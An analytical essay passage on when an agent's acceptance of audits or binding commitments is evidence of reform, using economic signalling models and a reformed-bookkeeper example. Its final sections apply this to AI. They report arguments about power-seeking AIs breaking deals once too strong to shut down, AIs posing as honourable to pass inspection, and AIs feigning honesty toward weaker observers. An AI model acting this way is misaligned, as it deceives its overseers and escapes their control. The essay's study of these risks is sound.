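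Rigid commitments can also hurt the people they are supposed to protect. Law calls this danger overcommitment and illustrates it with a dispute over two bridges in Massachusetts. The state had chartered a company to build a toll bridge between Boston and Charlestown. It later chartered a competing bridge, which was to become free to cross once its investors had earned a set return. The first company sued. Justice Joseph Story thought that nobody would invest in bridges or railways if the state could ruin a successful company in this way. But in 1837 the majority of the Supreme Court declined to read a monopoly into a charter that did not mention one. If the court had read one in, the owners of old canals and turnpikes could have used their charters to block the railways.

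The owner faces a small version of this problem. If every transfer needs a second signature and the second signer is ill, a supplier may go unpaid. He could let the bookkeeper make exceptions in an emergency, but then he has to rely on her judgement about what counts as an emergency.

### Forgiveness, discretion and the end of supervision

Even perfect assurance would not give the owner grounds to forgive the bookkeeper because she has changed, to leave decisions to her discretion, or to end the audits. Yamagishi's work suggests that people who cannot move beyond supervision can lose opportunities. Committed relations protect people from being cheated, but people who stay in them give up more as better opportunities appear elsewhere, and trust helps people leave them. For example, an owner who can rely on the bookkeeper only under audit may have to forgo opening a second office where nobody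 could check her work.

Supervision may also do little to build the trust he would need to end it. In *Risk and trust in social exchange*, Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000) compared people who negotiated their exchanges with people who did each other favours without any agreement. The second group developed stronger trust and responded more to signs that a partner was trustworthy. According to the theory the experiment tested, this is because people can show that they are trustworthy only when their partners are at risk. However, the participants were not dealing with known thieves, and strong trust can be misplaced.

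Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* describes a related experiment. One player could entrust money to another, tripling the pot to $24, and the second player could then split it evenly or keep $20. In some games, players learned that their partner had chosen a binding contract for the first two rounds and then rejected it. The share who entrusted their money fell from 100% to about 40%. Two rounds of guaranteed good conduct had evidently not convinced most of them to trust their partner without a contract. But the rejection also gave them a reason for suspicion, so the drop might have been smaller if the contract had expired instead.

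Enforcement may also weaken people's own motivation to cooperate. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites a growing body of research in which devices for enforcing cooperation had this effect. If audits did the same to the bookkeeper, they would make it harder to stop auditing her, as well as harder to know when to stop.

Defenders of the enforcement view can reply that the owner doesn't owe her any of these things. He owes her wages and fair treatment, but not sole control of the accounts, and many firms require two signatures from employees they have never suspected. Forgiveness is commonly thought of as a gift, which the injured person may withhold or give without evidence of reform. On this view, nobody wrongs a bookkeeper by auditing her until she retires, though she may have missed something she wanted.

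I find this convincing for the bookkeeper, who can look for another job, but less so for someone under state supervision, who cannot leave. An offender who has served her sentence may have a right to be free of supervision, and the state would then have to release her even if no one could tell whether she had changed. The reply also leaves out the owner's interests. He may not owe the bookkeeper an end to the audits, but he pays for them every year, and a clean record under audit doesn't help him much in deciding when it would be safe to stop.

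## The view that accepting a binding is itself evidence

The bookkeeper's offer to be audited may be better evidence of her reform than her clean record is. If a bookkeeper who still meant to steal would have been less likely to make the offer, the owner should think better of her from the day she signs. This holds even if the audits are strict, as long as the terms appeal more to a sincere agent than to one feigning reform. Economists have studied when that condition is met for half a century.

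### Costs that differ between people

The theory began with hiring. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) compares hiring someone to buying a lottery ticket, because an employer cannot see in advance how productive an applicant will be. Some of the facts the employer sees are ones the applicant cannot change, such as her age or past criminal record. Spence calls these indices, and uses "signals" for things she can change at a cost, such as her education. The bookkeeper's theft is an index because she cannot undo it, while the bond and the audits are possible signals.

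Spence's main example has two groups of workers. Members of Group I produce output worth 1, and members of Group II produce output worth 2. A unit of education costs a Group I worker 1 in money and effort, but costs a Group II worker only half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least *e* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A Group I worker then gets 1 if she doesn't study and 2 − *e* if she does, so she won't bother as long as 1 > 2 − *e*. A Group II worker gets 2 − *e*/2 by studying, and will do so as long as that is more than 1. Both conditions hold when

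1 < *e* < 2

Employers who start out believing that educated workers are more productive will therefore find that they are right, even though education in this example doesn't raise anyone's productivity.

If study cost both groups the same, no value of *e* could separate them, because everyone would weigh the same cost against the same rise in pay. Spence calls the assumption that productive people can signal at lower cost "critical". Likewise, the bond and the audits must cost a reformed bookkeeper less than an unreformed one, where cost includes whatever the bookkeeper gives up by agreeing to them.

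Even when costs differ, signalling can waste resources and leave honest people worse off than if they had no way to prove themselves. A standard of 1.9 sorts the workers no better than a standard of 1.1 and uses up more of their time and money, so an owner who doubles the size of the bond may learn nothing extra. If the two groups are equally large, the productive workers end up with less than the 1.5 everyone would earn if nobody signalled.

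Employers can also believe that anyone below the standard is certainly unproductive and that those above it are an average mix of workers. If the two groups are equal in size and the standard is below 0.5, everyone will then study enough to meet it, just to avoid looking unproductive. Spence concludes that there can be "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". A firm that required a bond from every applicant with a record might create such a prerequisite.

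The available signals may also be too small or too large to work. Spence shows that if workers could get only one unit of education or three, one would be too little to tell the groups apart and three would be more than the productive workers would find worthwhile. A bookkeeper who could offer only her signature on a code of conduct or her life savings would have the same problem.

### Tied hands and sunk costs

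Governments have a similar difficulty when they threaten to fight or promise to defend an ally, since an irresolute government would say the same things. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) set out the distinction between tying hands and sinking costs that Reiter uses. Leaders who tie their hands are penalized only if they back down, for example when voters punish them for abandoning a public commitment, while leaders who sink costs bear them whatever they do later. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) traces the distinction to Spence's later work (1976), which separated signals that cost the seller something whatever the buyer does from contracts whose terms depend on what the buyer later learns.

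The bookkeeper ties her hands if she will lose her bond when funds go missing. She sinks a cost if she pays for a course in professional ethics. The bond constrains her, but the fee doesn't, because she won't get it back however she behaves. Sunk costs can still be a signal in a dispute between states, because a government that cares more about the territory will spend more to show it. But the course fee, like a large gift to charity, is unlikely to deter a thief who wants the job.

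Fearon analysed a game for each kind of signal and found that, in equilibrium, leaders never bluff with either. That is, they never take on the costs and then fail to respond when challenged. He also found that leaders do better on average by tying hands, which supports his advice to do so, although the risk of war, judged in advance, is greater. If the result about bluffing carried over to the owner's case, any agent who accepted a costly binding would be sincere. But Fearon notes that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in the games does not seem to operate in every real crisis, and he regards this as a puzzle.

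*Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) offers part of an answer. Mobilising troops sinks a cost, because the government has to pay for it whatever happens, but it also ties the government's hands, because a government with an army in the field has more to gain from fighting. In one example, a state can give up a piece of territory for a payoff of 0 or fight for it and get −0.02 at best, so it would rather give up. If it first spends 0.37 on its army, giving up leaves it with −0.37 and fighting leaves it with no worse than −0.05, so it will now fight, and a rival who knows this backs down.

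In Slantchev's model, some governments bluff when one act serves both purposes. A defender could arm heavily enough to discourage every bluffer, but when that would cost too much, it arms lightly and gives way to some opponents who would not have fought. Similarly, audits strict enough to deter every thief might cost an owner more than the thefts they would prevent. If he settles for cheaper audits, he should expect some of the bookkeepers who accept them to be feigning reform.

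Quek argues that Fearon's two categories leave out two others. An agent may pay a cost now or later, and the cost may or may not depend on whether it keeps its word, which makes four kinds of cost. A bond best fits the "reducible" kind, where the agent pays now and gets the money back by keeping its word. To test whether people find such signals convincing, Quek presented 1,707 American adults with a territorial dispute in which one country threatens another with war. The threat cost the first country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. High costs of every kind made the threat more credible, but low costs did so only if they were reducible.

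Politicians respond to costly signals too. In a survey experiment with members of the Israeli Knesset, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both tied hands and sunk costs made a threat look more resolute, though the size of the effect depended on the politicians' own foreign-policy leanings. These experiments measure whether observers believe a signal, not whether they would be right to believe a known wrongdoer. That depends on which wrongdoers volunteer to be bound.

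Someone who claims to have reformed usually wants to appear harmless, whereas Fearon's and Slantchev's governments want to appear ready to fight. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) models states trying to reassure each other, and finds that costly signals can work between trustworthy states if they will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states will. It applies this result to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts at reassurance towards the end of the Cold War. Laboratory experiments in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects that Kydd's model predicts.

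Joining an international organisation can also be a signal when the organisation is poor at enforcement. Martin (2017), in *International institutions*, argues that such organisations are weak commitment devices because they can impose only limited penalties on members who break their word, but that they can require sacrifices from governments that want to join. A government that makes those sacrifices may reveal something about itself even if nobody could later hold it to the rules.

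### Governments that feign reform for aid

Rodrik (1988), in *Promises, Promises*, modelled a case very close to the bookkeeper's. A developing country announces that it is abolishing its import tariffs. Its citizens have heard such promises before, and they can't tell which of two kinds of government they have. A "liberalizing" government thinks free trade is good for the economy and intends to keep tariffs at zero. A "redistributive" government wants tariff revenue to give to a group it favours, and is interested in reform only because foreign lenders and donors make their help conditional on it.

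The sincere government in Rodrik's model is never tempted to break its word, and would have no difficulty if people could tell that it was sincere.

The model covers two periods. In the first, the government removes the tariffs and people decide how much to spend and how much to save. In the second, the government can keep tariffs at zero or bring them back. Write *π* for the probability that people attach to the reform lasting, and *T* for the tariff they would otherwise face. The tariff they expect, on average, is

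(1 − *π*) × *T*

If people give the reform a 30% chance of lasting and think the old tariff would otherwise return at 50%, they expect a tariff of 35%. People who think imports will soon cost more buy them now and save less, which leaves less to invest and makes the country worse off. The loss grows roughly with the square of the expected tariff. It occurs even if the government keeps its promise, because by then people have already made their decisions. In the model, a sincere reform that nobody believes does as much harm as one that fails.

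Without foreign aid, the two governments would reveal themselves at once by setting different tariffs. Donors pay if tariffs fall to zero in the first period, but they can't insist on anything afterwards, since a country that has got through its crisis no longer needs them. Above a certain amount of aid, the redistributive government will give up one period's tariff revenue to get the money, so it does exactly what the liberalizing government does. Rodrik cites Zambia, where, by *The Economist*'s account in 1987, President Kaunda told the International Monetary Fund (IMF) "to get lost" and brought in a tighter version of the old policies.

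Rodrik calls this a hidden cost of aid. More aid also lets a feigning government set a higher tariff later, because the group it is taking from can lose more before reaching the minimum that the government must leave it. Aid can therefore harm the governments that most deserve it by making them look like the ones that are feigning.

To stand out, the sincere government has to do something that the other would not copy even for the aid. Abolishing the tariff is no longer enough, so it also subsidises imports. A redistributive government would be very reluctant to do this, because some of the subsidy would go to people outside its favoured group, and they would shift purchases from the second period, when it hopes to tax them, to the first, when it is paying them to buy. The subsidy is wasteful for the sincere government too, because it encourages people to spend when they should be saving.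 But it does less damage once people believe in the reform and stop expecting the tariff to return.

The sincere government pays the smallest subsidy that will stop the feigning government from imitating it, as long as that is less than the most it would pay to be believed. Otherwise it puts up with the disbelief. Promising to subsidise imports in the second period too would reduce the waste, since people would then have no reason to buy early, but everyone knows the government would have no reason to keep that promise. It could also ask for less aid, though Rodrik finds this worth considering only when the necessary subsidy is large. A sincere government that is short of tax revenue may be unable to afford the subsidy.

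Nothing binds either government in the second period, but the citizens still have good grounds to believe the one that made the sacrifice. This is a counterexample to the paradox's first premise, that observers should not rely on a commitment the agent can cancel. The premise holds for promises that require little sacrifice, but an unenforced promise can be worth relying on if it comes with a sacrifice that reveals enough about the agent.

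Rodrik cites as evidence a review of 37 trade liberalisations in 19 countries by Demetris Papageorgiou, Michael Michaely and Armeane Choksi. Reforms that began with major measures were substantially more likely to survive than gradual or hesitant ones, especially in countries with a long history of restrictions, and the reviewers guessed that credibility was part of the reason. Rodrik says this fits the model, but it would also fit other explanations. A government with firm political support can start boldly and see the reform through, even if nobody draws conclusions from the boldness. A large opening move may also create exporters and importers who will fight to keep it. Also, a large tariff cut is not the same as going beyond zero.

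In other models, the conditions attached to help are a way of telling borrowers apart. *IMF Conditionality as a Screening Device* (Marchesi and Thomas, 1999) shows how creditors could distinguish countries that would use debt relief to invest and repay from those that would not, by seeing which will undertake an IMF programme. In *IMF as Signal* (Jeong, 2025), the extra economic burdens of a programme can reveal what a government privately knows about the costs of reform. In Rodrik's model, donors ask for something that a feigning government can do for one period and then undo. Creditors learn more from a programme if its conditions deter feigning governments more than its money attracts them.

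### The bookkeeper's alternatives

The bookkeeper's choice can be put into numbers in the same way, using invented ones. Suppose the job is worth 50 to her whether she is sincere or feigning, and that the bond and the audits together cost her 10 in trouble, lost privacy and savings she can't touch. The audits are good enough that nobody who accepts them will steal. Accepting then gives either type

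50 − 10 = 40

A bookkeeper who refuses the audits can take a poorly paid job at another firm, which doesn't audit anyone. That job is worth 15 to a sincere bookkeeper and 55 to a feigning one, who could also steal 40 there. Accepting is worth 40 to either, so the sincere bookkeeper accepts and the feigning one refuses. The owner can therefore be confident that anyone who accepts is sincere, although he could never have learned this from the audits themselves.

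The two women have the same job offers on the same terms. They choose differently only because one of them would use the second job to steal. By accepting the binding, the sincere bookkeeper passes up a theft that nobody could have prevented, which brings her choice close to the restraint Maimonides asked for. Her choice is evidence about her values on the day she signs, and she could still relapse later.

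Now suppose the other firm also audits its staff, so that refusing is worth only 15 to either type. Both types then accept the binding and comply with it, so the owner learns nothing from the choice or from the clean record that follows. The paradox arises here because the feigning bookkeeper has no better outside option. The owner cannot solve it by making the binding harsher, because both types would accept a burden of up to 35 and refuse anything greater.

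Usually he won't know what alternatives she has. Take his earlier estimate of 0.30 that she is sincere, and suppose that every sincere bookkeeper accepts, along with every feigning one who lacks an unaudited job to go to. If half of the feigning bookkeepers have such a job, her acceptance should raise his estimate to

0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.35) ≈ 0.46

Suppose an owner thinks there is a 0.30 probability that his bookkeeper has reformed, and she then agrees to be audited. Assume that a reformed bookkeeper would always agree, and that an unreformed one would refuse if she had an offer of a job without audits. If nine in ten unreformed bookkeepers have such an offer, the owner's estimate should rise to about 0.81, and if none do, it should stay at 0.30. He might therefore learn more by asking about her other offers than by paying for another year of audits. Her agreement is better evidence if she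 turned down a job with sole charge of a till than if nobody else would hire her.

### Weaker and stronger audits

So far the audits have been good enough to prevent theft. Suppose instead that the accountant detects a theft with probability *p*. A theft gains the bookkeeper 30 if he misses it and costs her 20, out of the bond, if he catches it. Accepting the job and stealing is then worth, on average,

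40 + 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 70 − 50*p*

At a 20% chance of detection, this comes to 40 + 24 − 4 = 60. A feigning bookkeeper who could get 55 elsewhere now accepts, and so does a sincere one, who does the work for 40. The owner's lax audits fail to protect his money, and they also mean that accepting the job no longer distinguishes the sincere bookkeeper from the feigning one. At a 90% chance of detection, stealing is worth only 25. The feigning bookkeeper would get 40 by complying but 55 by going elsewhere, so she refuses, and acceptance again distinguishes the two.

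| Feigning bookkeeper's outside option | Chance of detection | Her best result if she accepts | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 20% | 60, by stealing | Accepts and steals |
| 55 | 90% | 40, by complying | Refuses |
| 15 | 20% | 60, by stealing | Accepts and steals |
| 15 | 90% | 40, by complying | Accepts and complies |

Enforcement destroys the evidence of reform that a record of compliance would otherwise provide. But stronger enforcement can make the choice to accept it better evidence, because a thief would want to avoid it. Suppose an owner replaces lax audits with strict ones for an employee who says she has stopped stealing. He may lose what he could have learned from watching her work, but learn more than he lost by seeing whether she agrees to the stricter audits.

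A thief who could get 55 elsewhere turns down the job once the chance of detection passes 30%, because accepting and stealing is then worth less than 55. A thief who could get only 15 elsewhere takes the job in any case, and keeps stealing until the chance of detection reaches 60%. So moderately good audits can turn away thieves with better alternatives while still leaving the owner exposed to the rest.

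When an agent has nothing to lose by accepting a binding, its acceptance is no evidence that it has reformed, however strict the audits. A convicted thief offered supervision instead of prison will nearly always take it. She may be sincere, but a judge can't infer that from her acceptance, because almost anyone would make the same choice.

### Large rewards for being believed

A defender of the paradox can also reply that the job is worth 50 only because of what the owner gives to people who accept, and that he is likely to give them more if he finds acceptance convincing. Suppose he raises the value of the job to 70. Accepting is now worth 60 to either type, which is more than the 55 that a feigning bookkeeper could get elsewhere, so both accept. Rodrik's two governments become indistinguishable for the same reason when the aid is large enough. Similarly, Spence noticed that if education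 raised output enough relative to its cost, everyone would invest heavily in it, and it might no longer distinguish anyone.

The owner can restore the signal by demanding a heavier burden, as Rodrik's sincere government does when it goes overboard. With the job worth 70, any burden above 15 deters the feigning bookkeeper, while the sincere one will tolerate up to 55. But as long as both types value the job and mind the burden equally, the sincere bookkeeper can't gain more than 55 without the feigning one accepting too. A job worth 200 would need a burden of more than 145, so beyond a certain point the owner has to offset any increase in the reward with an equal increase in the burden.

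The two types may not value the reward equally, which makes the defender's case even stronger. Given good evidence, the owner would most like to stop auditing the bookkeeper and give her sole control of the accounts. A sincere bookkeeper might value that trust at 5, for the convenience and the compliment. A feigning one values it for what she could take. If she values it at 30 and knows it will follow, she will accept the original terms, which are now worth 50 + 30 − 10 = 70 to her.

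The owner could still tell a sincere bookkeeper from a thief with a burden between 25 and 40. But if sole control were worth 50 to a thief, only a burden above 45 would deter her, and a sincere bookkeeper would refuse anything above 40, so no burden would separate them. This becomes more likely the more an agent could take once people trust it, so the signal is least dependable for the positions in which a mistake would do the most harm.

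## The view that an agent can bind itself from within

Rodrik's sincere government won belief by making a sacrifice. Some writers think an agent can do without both the sacrifice and the enforcer, because something in its makeup will stop it from breaking its word. If they are right, the paradox's first premise is false, and so is Hobbes's remark that a person bound only to himself is not bound. The owner would gladly employ such a bookkeeper, but he would have to be able to identify her. The view therefore requires both that some agents keep promises they could gain by breaking and that other people can sometimes tell who these agents are.

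### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank gave a well-known account of how emotions can bind an agent in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). A person who feels guilty about cheating passes up money that a colder person would take, so it is puzzling that people have such feelings. Frank's answer was that if others can see that someone would feel terrible about cheating them, they will offer her jobs and partnerships that they would not offer to a colder person. Guilt then acts as a commitment device, because she would feel it even if nobody found out that she had cheated, and she can't simply decide not to.

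This works only if other people can detect the feeling. Frank pointed to blushing, changes in vocal pitch, and movements of facial muscles that few people can control at will. These signs are hard to fake because people do not fully control them, though a good actor can produce some and an honest person may blush for other reasons.

Frank also explained why cheats don't die out. Suppose two honest partners earn 4 each, and an honest person who trusts a cheat earns 0. By giving up 1, she can study people closely enough to be sure of choosing an honest partner, which leaves her with 3. If a share *h* of people are honest, trusting the first person she meets earns her 4*h* on average, so checking is worthwhile only when *h* is below 0.75. Cheats therefore prosper when more than three-quarters of people are honest, because honest people stop checking, but they can't find partners when the share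 is lower. The population settles into a mixture of the two, so honest people always have some reason to worry about being cheated.

The owner has a more specific reason to distrust his ability to read her face. He hired the bookkeeper and worked alongside her while she was stealing, and he saw no sign of it. She may look wretched now, but she could look the same if she were sorry only that she was caught.

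### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) argued that keeping agreements can be rational even for someone without these feelings. He was answering a character of Hobbes's called the Foole, who accepts that it is rational to make agreements but asks why anyone should keep them. Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for himself. A constrained maximiser passes up such gains to keep to a fair arrangement that benefits everyone in it, provided he expects the others to keep to it too. The two may want exactly the same things but differ in what they will do to get them.

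The constrained maximiser gives up a gain whenever he could have cheated safely, but he benefits because other constrained maximisers will deal with him. Whether he gains overall depends on how well people can read one another. Gauthier called people translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guesswork but not with certainty.

He worked out how much visibility this takes. Give a value of 1 to cheating a partner who cooperates and 0 to being cheated. Cooperation is worth *c* to each side and going it alone is worth *n*, with *c* greater than *n* and both between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a straightforward maximiser takes one of them in. On average a constrained maximiser gets

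*n* + *rp*(*c* − *n*) − (1 − *r*)*qn*

and a straightforward one gets

*n* + *rq*(1 − *n*)

The first amount is larger when

*p*/*q* > (1 − *n*)/(*c* − *n*) + (1 − *r*)*n* / [*r*(*c* − *n*)]

If nobody could tell what anyone else was disposed to do, *p* and *q* would be equal and the left side would be 1. Constrained maximisers would then lose out, because the right side is always more than 1. If cooperating is worth two-thirds and acting alone one-third, the condition becomes *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*.

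| Share of constrained maximisers | How many times likelier recognition must be than deception | Highest tolerable chance of being taken in, if *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 38% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 27% |
| 30% | 4.3 | 18% |
| 10% | 11.0 | 7% |

Trustworthy people have to be better at spotting one another when they are rarer, and they may be fairly rare among people with a record of theft. Suppose 30% of such people are trustworthy and the owner judges character just well enough to meet the condition at that level, so that a reformed bookkeeper is 4.3 times as likely to strike him as trustworthy as one who is pretending. A good impression would then raise his estimate of the probability that she is sincere from 0.30 to 0.65. That is more than he would learn from 28 years of strict audits, but it still leaves about one chance in three that he is giving the accounts to a thief.

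Philosophers have disputed the argument even for agents who can read each other perfectly. In *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, Sobel (2020) describes Gauthier as setting two arguments about such agents against each other, one for each disposition. The argument for straightforward maximising is that, if everyone else's behaviour is held fixed, cheating serves an agent at least as well as cooperating. Gauthier replied that a transparent person can't hold others' behaviour fixed, because they treat her according to the disposition they see.

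This reply works until the others have acted. The owner hands over the accounts before the bookkeeper decides whether to steal. By then she already has the benefits of having looked trustworthy. She would do even better if she could drop the disposition at that point, so the owner needs to know both that she has it and that it will last.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs come closer to perfect transparency, and game theorists have used them to study what it would make possible. Their usual test is the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells each face two years. Either can inform on the other, which takes a year off his own sentence and adds two to his partner's. Whatever the other does, each prisoner serves a year less by informing, but if both inform they serve three years each instead of two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*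 explains that people who play repeatedly can reward or punish earlier moves. If they play only once, the standard analysis is that both inform.

Suppose each prisoner instead hands in a program to decide for him, and each program can read the other's code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a forum post surveying ways AI systems might bind themselves, traces the formal study of this idea, called program equilibrium, to Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. A simple program could stay silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself and inform otherwise. If both prisoners submit it, both stay silent, and neither can gain by submitting something else, so no punishment is needed. But the arrangement is fragile, because one extra space in the other program's text would make this program inform.

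In 2014 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, published a sturdier version called FairBot. It cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other to go first, but they are not. Write *A* for "the first FairBot cooperates", *B* for "the second FairBot cooperates", and □ for "it is provable that". FairBot's rule gives

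*A* ↔ □*B* and *B* ↔ □*A*

Now suppose someone could prove "*A* and *B*". Then *A* would be provable and so would *B*, and by the rule both programs would cooperate. In symbols,

□(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*)

The logician Martin Löb proved that any system that can prove a statement of this form, □*X* → *X*, can also prove *X*. So "*A* and *B*" is provable, and the two programs cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. When FairBot faces a program that always informs, it finds no proof of cooperation and informs too. A variant called PrudentBot also exploits certain "suckers" while still cooperating with programs that provably cooperate with it.

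FairBot is a clear counterexample to the claim that only an outside enforcer can make a commitment credible. It cannot depart from its rule once the other player's move is known, because the program consists only of that rule. However, the players need some assurance that the code they read is the code that will run. The organiser provides this in a tournament, but somebody else would have to provide it elsewhere.

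*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, which draws on work up to about 2020, gives reasons to doubt that real AI systems could read each other this way. Training produces large, untidy systems rather than short programs. Biologists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and still can't predict much of its behaviour. An AI that rebuilt itself to be readable might first have arranged something in its surroundings that its code would not reveal. People share an evolutionary history and practise reading each other all their lives, so they might be better at this than separately trained AI systems. The post suggests that AI systems could jointly build a far more capable arbitrator to check their intentions. They would then rely on an outsider again, though one that verifies promises rather than punishing those who break them.

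### Commitments that nobody can see

At the other extreme, an agent's inner restraint might be real but completely invisible to others. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) uses the example of borrowers to study what such restraint would be worth. A borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower later repays or defaults. If she defaults, a court gives the investor everything she owns. A borrower who owns more is therefore more committed to repaying, but only she knows how much she owns.

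Suppose one kind of borrower owns 0.1 and another owns at least 0.75. If investors could tell them apart, the richer borrower would offer 50% interest, borrow 0.5 and gain 0.25. The poorer one could credibly offer only about 9%, and would gain 0.083. Li proves that when investors can't tell them apart, both gain 0.083 in every equilibrium that passes the Intuitive Criterion. Under this standard test, investors do not attribute a surprising offer to a borrower who would lose by making it whatever investors believed.

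Rich and poor borrowers can't keep sharing an average deal either. Suppose four borrowers in five are rich and every borrower offers 50% interest. The investor, allowing for defaults, lends 0.2. A rich borrower repays and gains 0.1, while a poor one defaults and gains 0.3. But a rich borrower could offer slightly under 20% instead. An investor who was sure of repayment would still lend almost 0.2 at that rate, and the rich borrower would gain about 0.16. The lower rate doesn't help a borrower who plans to default, because she never pays the interest, and the slightly smaller loan leaves her worse off. So the investor should conclude that the lower offer comes from someone who will repay, and rich borrowers will abandon the shared deal. The lower offer can't last either, because poor borrowers will copy it once the shared deal has gone, leaving only terms that the least committed borrower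 would honour.

The proportions make no difference. Even if only one borrower in a thousand were poor, she would set the terms for everyone.

Li's model is about assets and legal penalties, but much of it carries over to conscience. In a version about conscience, bookkeepers would differ only in how guilty they would feel about stealing, and only they would know this. Guilt compensates nobody, and Li extends the result to penalties of this kind, such as a fine that a government agency pays but the unpaid supplier never receives. This extension covers equilibria in which the other side does not randomise. If the result applied, an owner would trust a bookkeeper with a strong conscience no more than the one with the weakest.

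Li's model fits the reformed bookkeeper imperfectly. Li's borrowers all gain equally from keeping their word, whereas she might also enjoy honest work more than a thief does, which would give her other ways to distinguish herself. The model covers a single deal, and Li notes that studies of repeated relationships reached the opposite conclusion about whether hidden commitment matters. The result also depends on the Intuitive Criterion. Without it, the shared deal at 50% survives, and that deal leaves everyone better off, including the investor.

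Frank and Gauthier can accept the theorem, because Li assumes that nobody can verify the borrower's type and they hold that people partly can. Their view is harder to reconcile with another of Li's results, that a credit rating agency helps borrowers by publishing information about them only if some of its ratings rule out the least committed type altogether. A blush or a steady gaze only changes the odds that someone is that type, which in Li's model doesn't help at all. The model probably understates how much such signs help in hiring, since most employers do act on odds. Still, the result suggests that partial visibility is a weaker basis for credibility than Gauthier's condition implies.

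### Can an AI give its word?

These questions have become practical for people considering bargains with AI systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI that might try to seize power, but could not be sure of succeeding, might cooperate if given the option. Such a deal would often depend on the AI keeping its side after it had become too powerful to shut down.

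Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI do not expect training to give an AI a human-like sense of honour. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, starts from an account of honour much like Frank's. Keeping promises helps people's reputations, and evolution could more easily give people a general distaste for cheating than make them keep only the promises that affect their reputations. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a quirk of human history, and doubt that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI during training, will produce the same distaste. Even among people, it often fails to prevent cheating when one side becomes much stronger. European settlers, for example, broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

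Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that even if an AI could bind itself, people could not distinguish a real commitment from a lie or an honest mistake. They compare these people to someone buying a used car for $8,000 that is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. The purchase makes sense only if the chance that the car runs is above 80%, and the seller's assurances do not help. The AI could offer tools for inspecting its mind, but people could not check the tools. Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI would most likely keep its deals with those who can see through it and cheat everybody else.

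They also argue that a weak AI can't bind the stronger one it will become. It might promise sincerely, as a four-year-old might, but few adults feel bound by what they promised at four. To rely on the promise, people would have to predict from the weak system how the stronger one would decide.

The forum user Kaarel is more hopeful in *Honorable AI*. Kaarel imagines finding a human-level AI that keeps its word even in extreme situations, and offering it half the universe if it prevents anyone from building other advanced AI for 1,000 years. The AI would then be free to make itself more capable. Kaarel thinks the plan is far too slow for a race between companies, and defends it mainly as evidence that making a safe, powerful AI is a solvable problem.

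The main argument is that honour is a more natural trait than the alternatives. An AI that shared human values would have to match a vast amount of detail in what people care about. An honourable one needs only to refuse to lie and to be able to make itself into something that will do what it has said. If such an AI wanted the deal, it could not falsely say yes, so it would make itself into something that would keep the deal. Kaarel puts the chance that a randomly chosen human-level mind is honourable enough at about one in ten billion, but considers this enormously higher than the chance that such a mind shares human values.

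The two sides hardly disagree about the typical AI. Kaarel also expects that the first human-level system will probably not be honourable, and that training a system on tests of integrity would mostly produce one that only looks honourable. They disagree about whether people with plenty of time could find an exception. Kaarel suggests generating many candidates and rejecting any that fail a demanding inspection, which would cover each one's record of keeping promises and what it had written privately about cases such as Parfit's hitchhiker. In that puzzle, a driver who reads people well will rescue a man from the desert only if the man really will pay once they reach town.

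Honourable candidates would be so rare that the inspection would have to be extremely accurate. If one candidate in ten billion is honourable, a test that wrongly passes one dishonourable candidate in a million will let through about ten thousand impostors for every honourable one. A candidate that suspected people were looking for honourable AIs would also have a reason to pose as one. Kaarel calls that situation "extremely cursed" and would prefer to discard any candidates that had worked out what people were looking for.

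Kaarel answers the point about the stronger later self by saying that the AI might not need to grow much. A mind at the top of the human range that ran a hundred times faster and could copy itself might be able to do the job, and the promise could forbid it to go further until the job was finished. Kaarel also thinks a mind can preserve a commitment through careful self-improvement far more easily than people can design a trustworthy mind from scratch. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the idea of early selection in *If Anyone Builds It*, saying that a system trained to talk like an honourable person may really behave like one while it is weak and stop when it becomes a superintelligence.

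In the comments on *Honorable AI*, a user called TsviBT raises the worry that being honest only with those who can check is more natural because it is more profitable. Kaarel replies that an agent benefits if it can truthfully say it will deal fairly even with people who can't read it, because more of them will then make it offers. The agent could lie about this, but Kaarel argues that an agent that lied to its own community about its principles would find it hard to plan anything with them. TsviBT answers that such an agent might be honourable among its own kind, pretend to be so for any simple-minded aliens who were watching, and reconsider once it was cleverer. The exchange ends without agreement, and Kaarel admits to not knowing of any particular person who would be more than 90% likely to make a promise like this to aliens and keep it.

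### What a promise adds

If the owner can read the bookkeeper well enough to see that she will keep a promise not to steal, he can presumably also see that she no longer wants to steal, so he has no reason to ask for the promise. The same objection applies to AI. People who could inspect a system closely enough to trust its word might also be able to inspect its aims, in which case they would learn nothing new from its promise.

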